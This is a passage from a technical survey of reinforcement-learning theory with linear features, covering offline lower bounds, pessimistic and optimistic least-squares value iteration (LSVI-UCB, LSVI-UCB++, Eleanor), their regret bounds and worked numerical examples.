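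This growth depends on how much the data differ from what the policy encounters. Suppose the average of φφᵀ one step after the data, with the policy choosing the next action, is at most Cₕ times its average in the data at that step. Wang and colleagues show that the squared error of least-squares policy evaluation is then at most C₁C₂…C_H/√n times a polynomial factor. If every Cₕ is close to 1, as when the data come from the policy itself, it is enough for that policy's Q-function to be linear. Over ten steps, the product is about 2.6 if each factor is 1.1 and 1,024 if each is 2.

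### Covering every reachable state is not enough either

Realizability is insufficient even when the data cover all reachable states. Chen and Jiang conjectured this in 2019, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their proof addresses the objection that the data in Wang and colleagues' example omit the states that matter.

Their coverage condition, concentrability, requires that no policy reach any state-action pair at any step with more than C times its probability in the data. In their example, C is 16, there are two actions, and every policy's Q-function is one of two known functions. With those two functions as features, every Q-function is linear with d = 2. Yet any algorithm that uses fewer than a constant times S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states, loses a constant fraction of the largest possible value in the worst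 case.

A three-step version of the example works as follows:

1. At the start, the first action leads to a known reward of 3/8. The second leads to a random state from a hidden subset of a large set of intermediate states.
2. A state in the hidden subset leads to X, which pays 1, with probability α, and otherwise to Y, which pays nothing.
3. An intermediate state outside the subset leads to Z with probability β, and otherwise to Y. Z pays α/β, so every intermediate state is worth α.

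The dataset samples all intermediate states equally, including those that no policy can reach. It contains transitions into Z but never the reward there. There are two possibilities:

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of states in the hidden subset | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| α | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| β | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Transitions in the data that lead to X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Transitions in the data that lead to Y | 1/2 | 1/2 |
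| Transitions in the data that lead to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Value of the first action | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Value of the second action | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The best action differs between the cases, but the overall frequencies in the data are identical. In effect, the learner can tell the cases apart only from repeated samples of the same intermediate state, which are rare when there are many intermediate states. Foster and colleagues call the problem over-coverage, because the unreachable states in the data obscure what happens in the reachable ones. An online learner would avoid this problem by trying the second action a few times.

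The lower bound grows slowly with the number of states S. With a trillion states, the constants in the proof rule out success only with about 500 samples or fewer. But the bound grows without limit as S does, so no guarantee can depend only on d, H, the accuracy and the concentrability constant.

A second theorem covers data collected by running policies. The number of samples must then be at least a constant times the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)). Both theorems apply to data recorded as separate transitions, and Foster and colleagues leave open whether recording whole trajectories would help.

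Closure fails in this example because the hidden subset affects some backups. Backing up the first case's values, in which Z is worth 1/3, with the second case's transitions gives 1/2 inside the hidden subset and 1/6 outside it, even though all intermediate states have the same features.

Other assumptions can replace closure. Foster and colleagues note that realizability and concentrability are enough when transitions are deterministic. They also cite an algorithm by Xie and Jiang that needs only realizability and data that cover every possible next state of every state-action pair. Under that coverage condition, the dataset would have to include the reward at Z.

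### Covering one policy under low inherent Bellman error

Full coverage is unrealistic for most datasets. Golowich and Moitra give the example of driving, where we shouldn't expect much data from cars going off cliffs. A more modest aim is to do at least as well as any policy that the data cover well. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline learning, describes this as a change of objective, since the target is now a covered policy, which may not be optimal.

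The usual method is pessimism, which chooses a policy using a deliberately low estimate of its value. This gives low estimates to actions that the data cover poorly, which might otherwise look good by chance. Earlier pessimistic algorithms assumed that the backups for every policy in some class keep linear functions linear. Golowich and Moitra assume only a low inherent Bellman error. Their guarantee was the first to require coverage of only a single policy, even in the case of exact closure, where that error is zero.

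They measure coverage of a policy π by

C(π) = Σₕ √( n E_π[φₕ]ᵀ Σₕ⁻¹ E_π[φₕ] ),

where n is the size of the dataset, Σₕ is the sum of φφᵀ over its samples at step h, and E_π[φₕ] is the policy's average feature vector at that step. This condition is weak because only the average has to be covered. In the three-state process, a policy that chooses p = 0 half the time and p = 1 half the time has the average (0.5, 0.5). Data with p = 0.5 cover it well, even though they determine the value of neither choice.

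Let ε be the inherent Bellman error, B the limit on the length of the weight vectors, and ε₀ a tolerance that the user chooses. With probability 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a policy whose value falls short of that of any comparison policy π by at most a constant times

[ d^(3/2) B H √ε log(1/ε) + B H d √(log(dnBH/(ε₀δ))) / √n ] × (H + C(π)),

plus ε₀. This requires ε to be at most a small constant times 1/(B²H²d³). The running time is polynomial in d, H, n, 1/ε₀ and log(B/δ).

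The algorithm alternates between a critic and an actor. The critic solves a convex optimisation problem to find the lowest value for the current policy that is consistent with the data. The actor sums the weights from all the critic's past solutions, adds Gaussian noise, and acts greedily on the result.

The noise is why √ε appears instead of ε. The proof that closure extends to greedy policies takes derivatives with respect to the weights. If closure holds only approximately, a function within ε of a linear one can have a very different derivative. Averaging over noise of size σ smooths the function and limits the error in the derivative to about ε/σ, but the noise also makes the policy worse by about σ. The sum ε/σ + σ is smallest at σ = √ε, where both terms are about √ε.

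Golowich and Moitra prove that no offline algorithm can avoid this rate. Every such algorithm falls short of the comparison policy on some problem by at least a constant times √ε + 1/√n, even with two features, two steps, four actions and a coverage parameter for that policy bounded by a constant.

In a simplified version of their construction, a state at the second step has two actions with features (1, 1 − ε/2) and (−1, 1 + ε/2). The data show that the second reward weight is 1, but not whether the first is 1 or −1. A policy that chooses at random gets an average reward of nearly 1 either way. A learner who relies only on the known weight picks the second action for its extra ε, and gets almost no reward if the unknown weight is 1.

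Choosing at random would solve this case, so the full construction adds a chain of states in which the difference between the actions grows in steps of about ε until it reaches about √ε. At the far end, a learner that ignores the difference loses about √ε. But neighbouring states are so similar that the learner can't safely switch from random choice to greedy choice anywhere along the chain.

For ε = 0.0001, the unavoidable loss is of order 0.01, and halving it requires features four times as accurate. With full coverage, or online, the loss from imperfect closure grows only linearly with ε. However, the lower bound uses a comparison policy that is not optimal, and Golowich and Moitra leave open whether the linear rate holds when the comparison policy is optimal.

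### Replacing closure by reweighting the data

Evaluating one fixed policy is easier than finding a good one, and several methods can do so without closure. LSTDQ skips the repeated regressions and solves directly for the weights that stay unchanged after a backup and projection. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) calls LSTDQ one of the few algorithms with guarantees under realizability alone, but adds that coverage without closure is poorly understood even for linear functions.

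In the two-state example with γ = 0.95 and a share p of samples from the first state, LSTDQ solves (0.2 − 1.1p)w = 0. This gives the correct answer, w = 0, for every p except 2/11, where any weight satisfies the equation. Near that value, small sampling errors produce large errors in the weight, even though both states are well represented in the data. LSTDQ fails on Foster and colleagues' example even in the limit of infinite data, because both cases produce the same equation and the weights for both satisfy it.

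Fitted Q-evaluation, the counterpart of LSVI for a fixed policy, has the same mismatch between the error that the backup shrinks and the error that the regression minimises. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, keep the repeated regressions but weight each sample by how often the policy visits that state-action pair divided by how often the pair appears in the data, with both frequencies expressed as probabilities.

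More exactly, the visits come from an imaginary run that starts in a state from the dataset, follows the policy, and continues after each step with probability β. At least a share β of all visits come from the step before. Moving one step ahead can therefore multiply the average squared difference between two functions by at most 1/β. The backup also multiplies the difference by γ, and the projection doesn't increase it, so each round of backup and regression shrinks the typical difference by a factor of

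γ/√β,

which is below 1 whenever β exceeds γ². No closure is needed. If the policy's Q-function is linear, the iteration converges to it. Otherwise, the final error is at most 1/(1 − γ/√β) times that of the best linear approximation.

This fixes the two-state example. With equal numbers of samples from the two states and β = γ = 0.95, the imaginary run spends 2.5 per cent of its time in the first state, so samples from that state get weight 0.05 and samples from the second get 1.95. Each sweep then multiplies the fitted weight by 0.956, compared with 1.14 before. The general guarantee for these values is a factor of at most √0.95, or about 0.975.

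This method requires data that cover the states and actions the policy reaches, and the ratio must be known or estimated. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (Van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) estimates the ratio with another sequence of fits, which minimise Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions, instead of squared error. The exact update for the ratio shrinks this divergence by a factor of γ, and fitting by the same measure preserves the convergence. Closure is again unnecessary, but the class of functions must contain the true ratio or a good approximation to it.

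When the data don't cover every state-action pair the policy reaches, a variant of the method counts only the rewards received before the policy first reaches an uncovered pair. If rewards are never negative, this gives a lower bound on the policy's value.

The results are consistent with Foster and colleagues' lower bound because they assume the ratio can be represented, which is a strong requirement. In the lower-bound example, the ratio for the second action is zero outside the hidden subset and positive inside it. A function class containing the ratio for every possible subset is exponentially large in the number of states, even though two features represent every Q-function. The guarantees also concern one fixed policy, so a learner searching for a good policy would need a new ratio each time the policy changed.

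## Exploration in linear MDPs: optimistic least-squares value iteration

A learner that gathers its own data can fill gaps in coverage, but it can only sample state-action pairs that it reaches by playing, and it has to accept the rewards it gets along the way. Regret measures the expected reward lost while learning by summing, over K episodes, the difference between the optimal value of the starting state and the value of the policy the learner used. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average loss per episode goes to zero.

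Jin and colleagues proved that LSVI can explore a linear MDP efficiently if it adds a bonus for poorly covered actions. Their method, LSVI-UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), runs in polynomial time without a simulator, and its regret over K episodes grows like √K. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) presents the same algorithm with the same guarantee.

### The algorithm

Before each episode, the learner refits its estimates to all earlier episodes, working backward from the last step. It then plays one episode:

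1. At step h, form the Gram matrix Λₕ = λI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ. The sum runs over the feature vectors from step h of every earlier episode, I is the identity matrix, and λ is 1.
2. Compute the weights wₕ = Λₕ⁻¹ Σ φᵢyᵢ, with targets yᵢ = rᵢ + maxₐ′ Q̂ₕ₊₁(sᵢ′, a′).
3. Set Q̂ₕ(s, a) = min{ φ(s, a)·wₕ + β√(φ(s, a)ᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ(s, a)), H }, and move back one step.
4. Once Q̂₁ is ready, play the episode, taking the action with the largest Q̂ₕ at each step, and record what happens.

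Λₕ is now a sum over samples, whereas in the previous section it was an average. The second line is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weights. The penalty makes Λₕ invertible even when the data don't cover every direction. In the first episode there are no data, so the weights are zero and only the bonus distinguishes the actions. Clipping at H is safe because no policy can earn more than H.

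### The bonus as a sample count

Jin and colleagues interpret m = 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) as the effective number of samples in the direction φ. The bonus is then β/√m, which shrinks at the same rate as the standard error of an average. Jamieson, in *Linear MDPs and Online RL*, checks this against the tabular case, where each state-action pair has its own indicator feature and m is λ plus the number of visits to that pair.

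When pairs share features, a sample from one also counts partly toward others. In the earlier three-state process, the features have the form (p, 1 − p). Suppose the learner has 98 samples at some step, all with p = 0.5:

| p | Effective samples | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.10β |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 7.4 | 0.37β |
| 0 or 1 | 2.0 | 0.71β |

These samples determine the sum of the two weights accurately but give no information about their difference. One more sample, at p = 1, raises the effective count there from 2.0 to 3.0 and the count at p = 0 from 2.0 to 2.8, although the learner has never tried p = 0. The value at p = 0.5 is already well known, so learning about one end also gives information about the other.

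The theorem sets β to a constant times dH times the square root of a logarithm. If we ignore the constant and the logarithm, the bonus exceeds H until the effective count passes d². With ten features, an action's estimate therefore usually stays at the cap of H until its direction has about 100 effective samples.

### Where the next value stops being linear

The next regression uses V̂ₕ(s) = maxₐ Q̂ₕ(s, a), which is not the greedy value of any linear function. In the table, the bonus at p = 0.5 is 0.10β, but if the bonus were linear it would be 0.71β, the average of its values at the two ends. Clipping is also nonlinear.

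Jamieson identifies this as the step where Bellman completeness is no longer enough, since closure guarantees nothing about the backup of such a function. The step still works in a linear MDP, where the backup of every bounded function is linear.

### Bounding the regression error

The proof depends on one inequality. With high probability, at every step of every episode and for every state-action pair,

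| φ(s, a)·wₕ − (Tₕ Q̂ₕ₊₁)(s, a) | ≤ β√(φ(s, a)ᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ(s, a)).

The bonus is at least as large as the regression error. Jin and colleagues prove this by bounding the noise in the targets and then showing that the estimate extends to state-action pairs the learner has never seen.

If V̂ₕ₊₁ were fixed in advance, each target would be a linear function plus an error with mean zero and size at most about H. A 2011 inequality by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári would then limit the effect of these errors on a prediction to about H√d × √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), even if the learner chose each feature vector in response to earlier results.

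But V̂ₕ₊₁ depends on the same episodes. The next state in a sample from step h is also the starting state of the sample for step h + 1, so it influences the regression that produces V̂ₕ₊₁. Given V̂ₕ₊₁, the errors no longer average to zero. With a generative model, LSVI avoids this by drawing fresh samples for each step, whereas LSVI-UCB reuses every episode.

Jin and colleagues therefore prove the bound for all the functions that the algorithm could produce. Each one has the form

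V(s) = min{ maxₐ [ φ(s, a)·w + β√(φ(s, a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(s, a)) ], H },

so d weights and a d × d matrix determine it. A finite list of N functions can approximate the whole family closely, and log N is about d², up to logarithmic factors, because the matrix has d² entries. For the bound to hold for the whole list with probability 1 − δ, each function may fail with probability at most δ/N. This replaces log(1/δ) in the noise bound with log(N/δ), and the bound grows from H√d to Hd. The size of the list doesn't depend on the number of states.

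Next, the estimate has to carry over to unseen pairs, since in a large state space the learner may never visit the same neighbourhood twice. Ignoring the reward, the regression predicts the expected next value at φ as a weighted sum of the observed next values, Σ φᵀΛ⁻¹φᵢ V̂(sᵢ′). Without noise, each V̂(sᵢ′) would equal its expectation, which is φᵢ·∫ V̂ dμ in a linear MDP. The sum then becomes

φᵀΛ⁻¹ (Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ) ∫ V̂ dμ.

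The matrix in parentheses is Λ − λI, so multiplying it by Λ⁻¹ gives nearly the identity. The result is the correct answer, φ·∫ V̂ dμ, minus a small term from the ridge penalty. This term is at most about H√d × √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), so the bonus covers it. The cancellation works because linear transitions guarantee that every sample shares the same vector ∫ V̂ dμ.

### From optimism to regret

The inequality implies that the estimates are optimistic, meaning that Q̂ₕ is never below Qₕ*. The proof is by induction backward from the end of the episode, where both are zero. Suppose Q̂ₕ₊₁ is at least Qₕ₊₁* everywhere. A backup preserves this order, so Tₕ Q̂ₕ₊₁ is at least Qₕ*. The regression estimate falls below Tₕ Q̂ₕ₊₁ by at most the bonus, so adding the bonus makes it at least Qₕ*. This remains true after clipping at H, because Qₕ* is at most H.

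Optimism removes the part of LSVI's loss that came from underestimates along the optimal policy's path, so only overestimates remain. At each step, Q̂ₕ exceeds the backup of Q̂ₕ₊₁ by at most the regression error plus the bonus, or twice the bonus. The expected loss in an episode is therefore at most the expected sum of

2β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

along the path that the learner itself follows. A policy can lose a lot only if it is likely to visit poorly covered directions, and each such visit adds data there. This is why optimism suits online learning, while the offline learner in the previous section had to be pessimistic. The online learner gets to test its overestimates.

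The final step limits how often the learner can meet a poorly covered direction. Adding φφᵀ to Λ multiplies the determinant of Λ by 1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ. Since feature vectors have length at most 1, the determinant after K episodes is at most (λ + K/d)^d. Taking logarithms gives the elliptical potential lemma, which says that at each step h, over K episodes,

Σ φᵀΛ⁻¹φ ≤ 2d log(1 + K/(λd)).

With ten features and ten million episodes, the sum is at most about 276. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the square roots is at most about √(dK), up to a logarithmic factor. Multiplying by β, which is about dH, and by the H steps gives a regret of about

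dH × H × √(dK) = √(d³H⁴K) = √(d³H³T),

where T = KH is the total number of steps. The random differences between actual and expected outcomes add only about H√T. The guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the starting states.

### How many episodes this takes

The regret bound for LSVI-UCB doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. According to Jin and colleagues, the best possible regret for a tabular MDP with S states and A actions is about √(H²SAT). The LSVI-UCB bound is smaller when SA exceeds d³H, which is 10,000 state-action pairs for d = H = 10. On smaller problems, a tabular method has the better guarantee.

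To turn regret into a number of episodes, suppose that every episode starts in the same state and that the learner finally returns the policy from a randomly chosen episode. The expected loss of this policy is the regret divided by K, or about √(d³H⁴/K). Getting it below ε takes about

K = d³H⁴/ε²

episodes. With d = H = 10 and ε = 1, on a scale from 0 to 10, this is 10⁷ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The preprint of Jin and colleagues' paper gives d³H³/ε² episodes, which would be 10⁶, but this is a factor of H lower than their regret bound implies.

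Ten million episodes contain 10⁸ steps. With a generative model, the earlier bound for LSVI was d²H⁵/ε², or 10⁷ samples. The online learner's bound is larger by a factor of d, which comes from covering the whole family of value functions instead of using fresh samples.

The running time grows with the number of actions, because the algorithm maximises over actions at every recorded next state. The total is about d²AKT operations. This is polynomial, but with ten actions and the numbers above it comes to 10¹⁸ operations, which is a very large amount of computation.

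### When transitions are only approximately linear

Jin and colleagues prove that in a ζ-approximate linear MDP, where some linear model is within ζ of the true rewards and transitions, LSVI-UCB has a regret of at most about

√(d³H³T) + ζdHT.

The second term grows in proportion to the number of steps, since more data can't correct a bias in the model. It arises because each regression target can be off by about Hζ, and these errors can all push a prediction in the same direction. After k episodes, their combined effect can be as large as Hζ√(dk) × √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). To stay optimistic up to a small error, the algorithm increases its bonus coefficient from one episode to the next, using

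βₖ = c(d√ι + ζ√(kd))H,

where c is a constant and ι is a logarithmic factor. The learner therefore needs to know ζ, or an upper limit on it, to set the bonus.

The extra loss per episode is about ζdH². With d = H = 10 and ζ = 0.001, this is 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. With ζ = 0.01 it is 10, so the guarantee is empty. For ζ = 0.001, the two terms of the bound are equal after 10⁷ episodes, and playing much longer barely improves the average. The result therefore shows that small errors don't make the algorithm break down, but the errors must be very small for the guarantee to be useful. It also covers only a mismatch between the features and a fixed process. Dynamics that change after training require a robust method.

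### Reaching the best possible rate

Jin and colleagues expected that a better bonus could remove a factor of √H from their bound, but they didn't know the best possible dependence on d. Lower bounds for linear bandits, the one-step version of the problem, grow like d√T, but the standard examples used to prove them don't satisfy the restrictions that linear transitions place on the features.

Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári later proved a lower bound of order d√(H³K), a factor of √(dH) below the regret bound for LSVI-UCB. Jamieson lists replacing the bonus with random noise as one way to improve the dependence on d, but the regret bound for that version of LSVI, d²H²√T, is worse than that of LSVI-UCB in both d and H.

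He, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, closed the gap with an algorithm called LSVI-UCB++. Its regret is at most about

d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸.

For large K the first term dominates, and it matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

The factor of √H comes from using the variance of the targets instead of their largest possible size. LSVI-UCB allows for noise of size H, or a variance of H², at every step. But the variances along an episode add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most about H², so the average per step is only about H. LSVI-UCB++ estimates the variance of each target and weights each sample by the inverse of this estimate, so noisy samples count less.

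Removing the factor of √d requires avoiding most of what the cover adds to the error bound. He et al. write the estimate V̂ as the optimal value function V* plus the gap V̂ − V*. V* doesn't depend on the data, so its noise can be bounded without a cover. The gap still requires one, but its variance becomes small as the estimates improve, so the cover then adds little to the bound.

To use this decomposition, the algorithm needs an upper bound on the gap, but V* is unknown. It therefore also computes a pessimistic estimate by subtracting a bonus instead of adding one. V* lies between the two estimates, so their difference bounds the gap.

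The algorithm sets each sample's weight when it records the sample and never changes it, so the limit on the gap must remain valid in later episodes. He et al. ensure this by taking the minimum of each newly computed estimate and the previous one, so that the optimistic estimate never increases. But after K updates, the estimate is a minimum of K functions, and covering all such minima would increase log N by a factor of K.

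The solution is rare switching, in which the algorithm updates its value estimates only when the determinant of the Gram matrix at some step has doubled since the last update. By the determinant argument above, this happens at most about dH log K times, which is a few thousand times in ten million episodes for d = H = 10. Rare switching also reduces the running time from about d²AHK² to d⁴H³AK, a factor of a thousand in this example.

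### A flawed proof and its repair

A year earlier, Hu, Chen and Huang (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, had claimed the same rate for a similar algorithm, LSVI-UCB+, which also used weighted regression and separated V* from the gap. To keep the variance bounds valid, it used an extra, "over-optimistic" value function that was supposed to stay above all later optimistic estimates.

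He et al. found an error in the proof of this property. The proof requires the expected value of an earlier optimistic estimate to be at least that of a later one. The justification given is that the over-optimistic function is above the later estimate, but this function is not the earlier optimistic estimate, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Without this property, the estimated variances may be too small for later episodes, and the bonus may no longer cover the error.

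In a revised version, Hu and colleagues acknowledge the error and repair the algorithm with rare switching. The rate they originally claimed was correct, and they credit its first valid proofs to He and colleagues and to Agarwal, Jin and Zhang, who reached it independently with a different algorithm.

### What the better rate is worth

Dividing the leading term by K gives about d²H³/ε² episodes. The two bounds compare as follows for d = H = 10 and ε = 1:

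| Algorithm | Leading regret term | Episodes needed | Episodes for d = H = 10, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | √(d³H⁴K) | d³H⁴/ε² | 10⁷ |
| LSVI-UCB++ | d√(H³K) | d²H³/ε² | 10⁵ |

The second figure is misleading in practice because it omits the term d⁷H⁸, which is 10¹⁵ here. No learner can lose more than HK in K episodes, so the full bound for LSVI-UCB++ guarantees nothing until K exceeds about 10¹⁴. It becomes smaller than the bound for LSVI-UCB only after about 10²³ episodes. LSVI-UCB++ may do much better in practice than its bound. The theorem establishes how regret must grow in the long run, but not which algorithm to use on a problem of this size.

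### Rewards that change from episode to episode

All these results assume that the reward function stays the same in every episode. In an adversarial linear MDP, the transitions are fixed but each episode has its own loss function, which an adversary chooses before learning starts. The losses are linear in the features, and their weights can change completely between episodes. Regret compares the learner with the best single policy in hindsight.

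LSVI-UCB isn't designed for this problem because its regressions pool the rewards from all earlier episodes, which makes sense only if they come from the same function. Transition data from earlier episodes remain valid, but the losses observed in them may not help predict those in the next episode.

The first regret bound for this setting when the learner doesn't know the transitions and sees only its own losses came in 2021 and grew like K^(14/15). At that rate, halving the average regret takes about 33,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many at √K. Later work improved the rate to K^(8/9), K^(6/7) and K^(3/4). A 2024 method reached √K, but its running time grew with the size of an exponentially large set of policies.

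Liu, Wei and Zhou (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm with √K regret. It needs only the total loss of each episode, not the loss at each step. They describe each policy by its expected feature vectors at all H steps, joined into one vector of length dH. A policy's expected loss is linear in this vector, so choosing a policy becomes a linear bandit problem whose actions are these vectors.

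The difficulty is that the learner doesn't know which vectors are achievable, because that depends on the transitions. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues starts with a convex set that is certain to contain all of them, and refines it as follows:

1. Choose target vectors from the current set, favouring those with low estimated losses in past episodes.
2. For each target, search for a list of policies whose average feature vector is close to it.
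3. If the data show that a target isn't achievable, cut it off with a linear inequality that, with high probability, keeps every achievable vector. Then choose new targets.
4. Once every target has a list, pick a target and one of its policies at random, and play that policy for one episode.

The search in the second item uses optimistic LSVI to look repeatedly for a policy with a low value under some known linear loss, based on the recorded transitions and a bonus for uncertainty. The resulting policy chooses actions at random, strongly favouring the better ones, rather than always taking the best. This makes it change smoothly with the loss, which keeps the cover of possible policies small.

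The regret is at most about d⁵H^(9/2)√K. For d = H = 10, this bound guarantees an average loss per episode of at most 1 relative to the best fixed policy after about 10¹⁹ episodes, compared with about 10⁷ for LSVI-UCB with fixed rewards. The dependence on K is optimal, but the dependence on d and H leaves a lot of room for improvement.

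## Exploration under Bellman completeness alone

LSVI-UCB adds bonuses that make its value estimates nonlinear, so it needs the backups of nonlinear functions to be linear. Bellman completeness guarantees linear backups only for linear functions, so a learner that assumes only completeness has to explore in another way. Such a learner doesn't need more samples, but it may need far more computation. The method with the best known guarantee requires solving an optimisation problem that may have no efficient solution, and every efficient method so far works only under extra conditions.

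### How a bonus breaks closure

Golowich and Moitra give a small example with one feature. The starting state has two actions, both with feature value 1. The first leads to a state whose two actions have feature values 1 and −1. The second leads with equal probability to a state whose actions have feature values 2 and 0 or to a state whose actions have feature values −2 and 0. All rewards are zero.

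Under a linear function with weight w, the next state has value |w| after the first action. After the second action, its expected value is the average of max(2w, 0) and max(−2w, 0), which is also |w|. The weight |w| therefore represents the backup exactly, so closure holds.

With a single feature, the LSVI-UCB bonus is b|φ| for some number b. In the first episode the fitted weight is zero, so each state's estimated value is its largest bonus. The next state's estimated value is b after the first action and 2b after the second. The two actions have the same feature, so no linear function can match both values.

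Clipping causes the same problem. In another of their examples, two actions with features 1 and 2 lead to states with features ±H and ±2H. The weight 1 gives those states the values H and 2H, which are proportional to the action features 1 and 2. If we clip at H, both values become H, and no single weight fits both actions.

### Eleanor: perturbing the weights

Zanette and colleagues keep the value function linear by perturbing its weights instead of its values. The LSVI-UCB bonus β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is the largest value of φ·ξ over all vectors ξ with ξᵀΛξ ≤ β². In effect, LSVI-UCB uses a different perturbation ξ for every state-action pair, so the result isn't linear. Their algorithm, Eleanor, uses a single perturbation ξₕ at each step h for all state-action pairs.

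Before each episode, Eleanor chooses ξ₁, …, ξ_H to make the estimated value of the starting state as large as possible, subject to three conditions at every step h:

1. The vector ŵₕ is the ridge regression solution for the targets rᵢ + maxₐ′ φ(sᵢ′, a′)·wₕ₊₁.
2. The weights used are wₕ = ŵₕ + ξₕ, where √(ξₕᵀΛₕξₕ) is at most a set limit αₕ.
3. The function φ(s, a)·wₕ stays within the allowed range at every state-action pair.

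Eleanor then plays the greedy policy for these weights. The third condition replaces clipping by excluding some weight vectors, so the resulting function is still linear.

Under exact closure, the weights of Q* satisfy all three conditions with high probability, so the estimated value of the starting state is at least the optimal value. Estimates for other states can be too low. For example, with features (p, 1 − p), adding (1, −1) to the weights raises the estimate where p > 1/2 and lowers it where p < 1/2. Zanette and colleagues prove that optimism at the starting state is enough.

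If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and every step has d features, the regret over K episodes is at most about

dH²√K,

which is smaller than the LSVI-UCB bound by a factor of √d. The saving comes from the list of value functions that the noise bound has to cover. Without a bonus, d weights determine each function, so the logarithm of the list's length is about d instead of d², and the bound on the noise is H√d instead of Hd. For d = H = 10 and a loss of at most 1, the guarantee needs about 10⁶ episodes, compared with 10⁷ for LSVI-UCB.

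Zanette and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, in a setting where one step's reward can be as large as the value of a whole episode. LSVI-UCB++ has a regret bound that is lower by a factor of √H for large K, but it assumes linear transitions and rewards of at most 1 per step.

If closure holds only approximately, with inherent Bellman error ε, Eleanor loses about a further H√d ε per episode. With d = H = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.3. LSVI had a similar loss when its samples could be chosen freely, so exploring online doesn't make the loss from imperfect closure much larger. Setting Eleanor's αₕ requires knowing ε or an upper bound on it.

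### Why Eleanor is hard to run

Eleanor's optimisation problem is hard because the perturbation at one step changes the regression targets at all earlier steps, and the maximum over actions makes the problem nonconvex. A search that only moves uphill may therefore stop at a local peak that isn't the highest.

Suppose the first action leads to one of d states at random. In state i, the two actions have features +1 and −1 in coordinate i and zero in all others. The value of the first action is then the average of |w₁|, …, |w_d|. If the data don't determine the sign of any weight, this average can have a separate peak for each of the 2ᵈ combinations of signs, which is about 10¹⁵ peaks for d = 50. We can solve this example easily by choosing each sign separately, but in general the choices interact, both within a step and across steps.

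Golowich and Moitra think the problem is unlikely to have an efficient algorithm. Zanette and colleagues are more hopeful. They point out that the first regret bound for linear MDPs also came from an impractical algorithm, and that a practical one followed. Even if the problem Eleanor solves is intractable, some other algorithm might explore efficiently.

### Efficient algorithms and their restrictions

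Four algorithms run in polynomial time under closure, each with a different restriction:

| Algorithm | Transitions | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| FRANCIS (2020) | Random | Some policy must reach every feature direction |
| PSDP-UCB (2024), by Golowich and Moitra | Random | Cost is exponential in the number of actions |
| Wu and colleagues (2024) | Deterministic | Needs a search over the features of all states and actions |
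| Mhammedi and colleagues (2026) | Deterministic | Needs the best action in a given state |

FRANCIS, by the same four researchers as Eleanor, explores without using rewards. It assumes that for every feature direction, some policy's expected features have a substantial component in that direction. Wu and colleagues explain that in a tabular problem, this means each state must be reached by some policy with a probability that isn't too small. This condition is strong because an unreachable state violates it, even though that state doesn't affect the value of any policy.

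For tabular problems and some others, an algorithm can avoid the condition by treating hard-to-reach states as terminal states with value zero, but this can destroy closure. In Golowich and Moitra's first example, cutting off the state with features −2 and 0 changes the second action's backup from |w| to max(w, 0). The first action's backup is still |w|, so the two no longer match when w is negative.

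### Bonuses with linear backups

Golowich and Moitra keep the bonuses but build them out of greedy value functions. Under closure, the expected next-step value of any greedy value function is linear in the current features, so the same is true of sums, differences and averages of such functions. Their basic bonus draws random weights w from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Λ⁻¹, and averages the greedy value:

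F(s) = E[ maxₐ φ(s, a)·w ].

The random weights vary most in directions with little data, so F tends to be large in states where the data cover some action poorly. In the example where the usual bonus failed, let σ be the standard deviation of w. After the first action, the average of |w| is about 0.80σ. After the second action, each of the two possible states has a bonus of about 0.80σ, so the backups now agree.

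This bonus is zero if all the actions in a state have the same features. That does no harm, because the choice between those actions does not affect the estimates.

A harder problem is that the bonuses grow from step to step. A bonus has to cover the regression error, and the regression targets include all the later bonuses. If each bonus had to be ten times the sum of the later ones, then in a ten-step problem the first bonus would be about two billion times the last. LSVI-UCB stops this growth by clipping, which isn't allowed here. Golowich and Moitra replace clipping with a combination of three greedy values:

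G(s) = maxₐ φ(s, a)·u + maxₐ φ(s, a)·v − maxₐ φ(s, a)·(u + v).

Suppose a state has two actions whose features differ by Δ. Then G is the smaller of |u·Δ| and |v·Δ| if u·Δ and v·Δ have opposite signs, and zero otherwise. For example, if the features are (0, 0) and (0.3, −0.5), u = (100, 0) and v = (0, 1), then G = 30 + 0 − 29.5 = 0.5. Although u points in a poorly covered direction, the bonus stays at 0.5 however large u becomes, because |v·Δ| = 0.5. Using both signs of u and v handles the cases where G is zero.

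The full bonus averages G over random choices of u and v, and adds a multiple of F. The averaging makes the method scale poorly with the number of actions. For the bonus to be large enough in a given state, u and v must fall close to two particular directions, which differ from state to state. Only the span of that state's features matters, and with A actions it has at most A dimensions. The chance of falling close enough therefore shrinks exponentially with A, and the bonus has to grow to compensate.

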